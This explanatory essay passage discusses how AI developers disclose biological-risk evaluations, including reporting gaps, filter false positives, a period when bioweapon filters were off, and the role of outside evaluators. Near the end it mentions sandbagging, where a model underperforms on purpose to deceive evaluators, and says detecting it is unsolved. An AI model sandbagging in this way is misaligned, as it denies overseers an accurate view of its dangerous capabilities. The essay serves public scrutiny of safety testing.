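Ho and Berg also found that the eight companies they reviewed differed widely in what they reported. Anthropic reported ten biological evaluations for Opus 4, and OpenAI reported four for o3 and o4-mini. As far as Ho and Berg could tell, xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek had not disclosed whether they ran any for their released models. Outsiders have no reason to lower their estimate of the danger when a company publishes no results, so its models shouldn't seem safer than those of a company that publishes worrying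 results.

Skeptics are right that precaution does some harm, because filters block legitimate biologists. Constantin (2026) reports in *'Access versus catastrophe'* that Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, though the company still barred dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology. If more precise filters halve the harm from a false alarm, safeguards become worthwhile at a probability of danger of about 2.4% instead of about 5%.

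Safeguards also have to be switched on, because a cautious reading of the test scores does not protect conversations that run without them. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes an 11-month gap in filtering that Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 Risk Report.

Once a company has accepted that its models have reached a capability threshold, new scores matter less for that threshold. A more capable successor has presumably reached it too, so the company mainly needs to know whether its safeguards hold. Anthropic says it may then give less detail about whether a model has crossed the threshold, because its assessment of the risk no longer depends much on the answer. That is reasonable for the company's own decision, but less helpful to people who want to know what would happen if someone stole the weights or if another developer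 published a model with similar scores.

### What developers could disclose

Some secrecy is necessary because realistic questions can be dangerous to publish, and even writing them can be risky. Smith, Rose and colleagues, in *Why we recommend risk assessments over evaluations for AI-enabled biological tools (BTs)*, warn that an evaluation built around a step in making a weapon may show people how to do that step. For specialized biology tools, they recommend starting with a literature review and expert interviews, and building tests only where these leave too much doubt. This would also be cheaper, since the tools differ so much that a test for one may be useless for another.

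Much of what companies leave out wouldn't help anyone make a weapon. Ho and Berg mention the range of possible scores, the elicitation methods and whether they were sufficient, and who did the expert probing. A company could also report where its thresholds came from, how many attempts the model had and how many questions it refused. Readers need all of this to judge how often the test might miss a dangerous model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers changes to the company's rules on redaction, so at least one developer treats how much it withholds as something it has to explain.

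Outside evaluators can see some material the public can't. They also have less reason than the developer to want a low score, and can run the same test on several companies' models. Ho and Berg suggest placing more trust in results from the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart CAISI, SecureBio and RAND. As of mid-2025, though, these groups tested models less often than the developers did, often had no access before release, and didn't name the models in some of their reports.

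Access has since improved for some models, including the pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 that SecureBio tested. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names METR and Frontier Design among the outside groups that tested the model before release. Besides the names, readers need to know which risks each group tested, how long it had, and whether it could use a version without safeguards.

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI now addresses some of these points. Developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories that develop the most capable models agree to elicit those models' abilities well enough to limit both underelicitation and deception such as sandbagging, and to match the effort a realistic attacker could make. They also agree to use independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions. Developers describe their tests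 in reports to the EU's AI Office but don't have to publish those reports in full, so outsiders can't easily check how well a company has complied. The code also doesn't solve the technical problem of detecting sandbagging.
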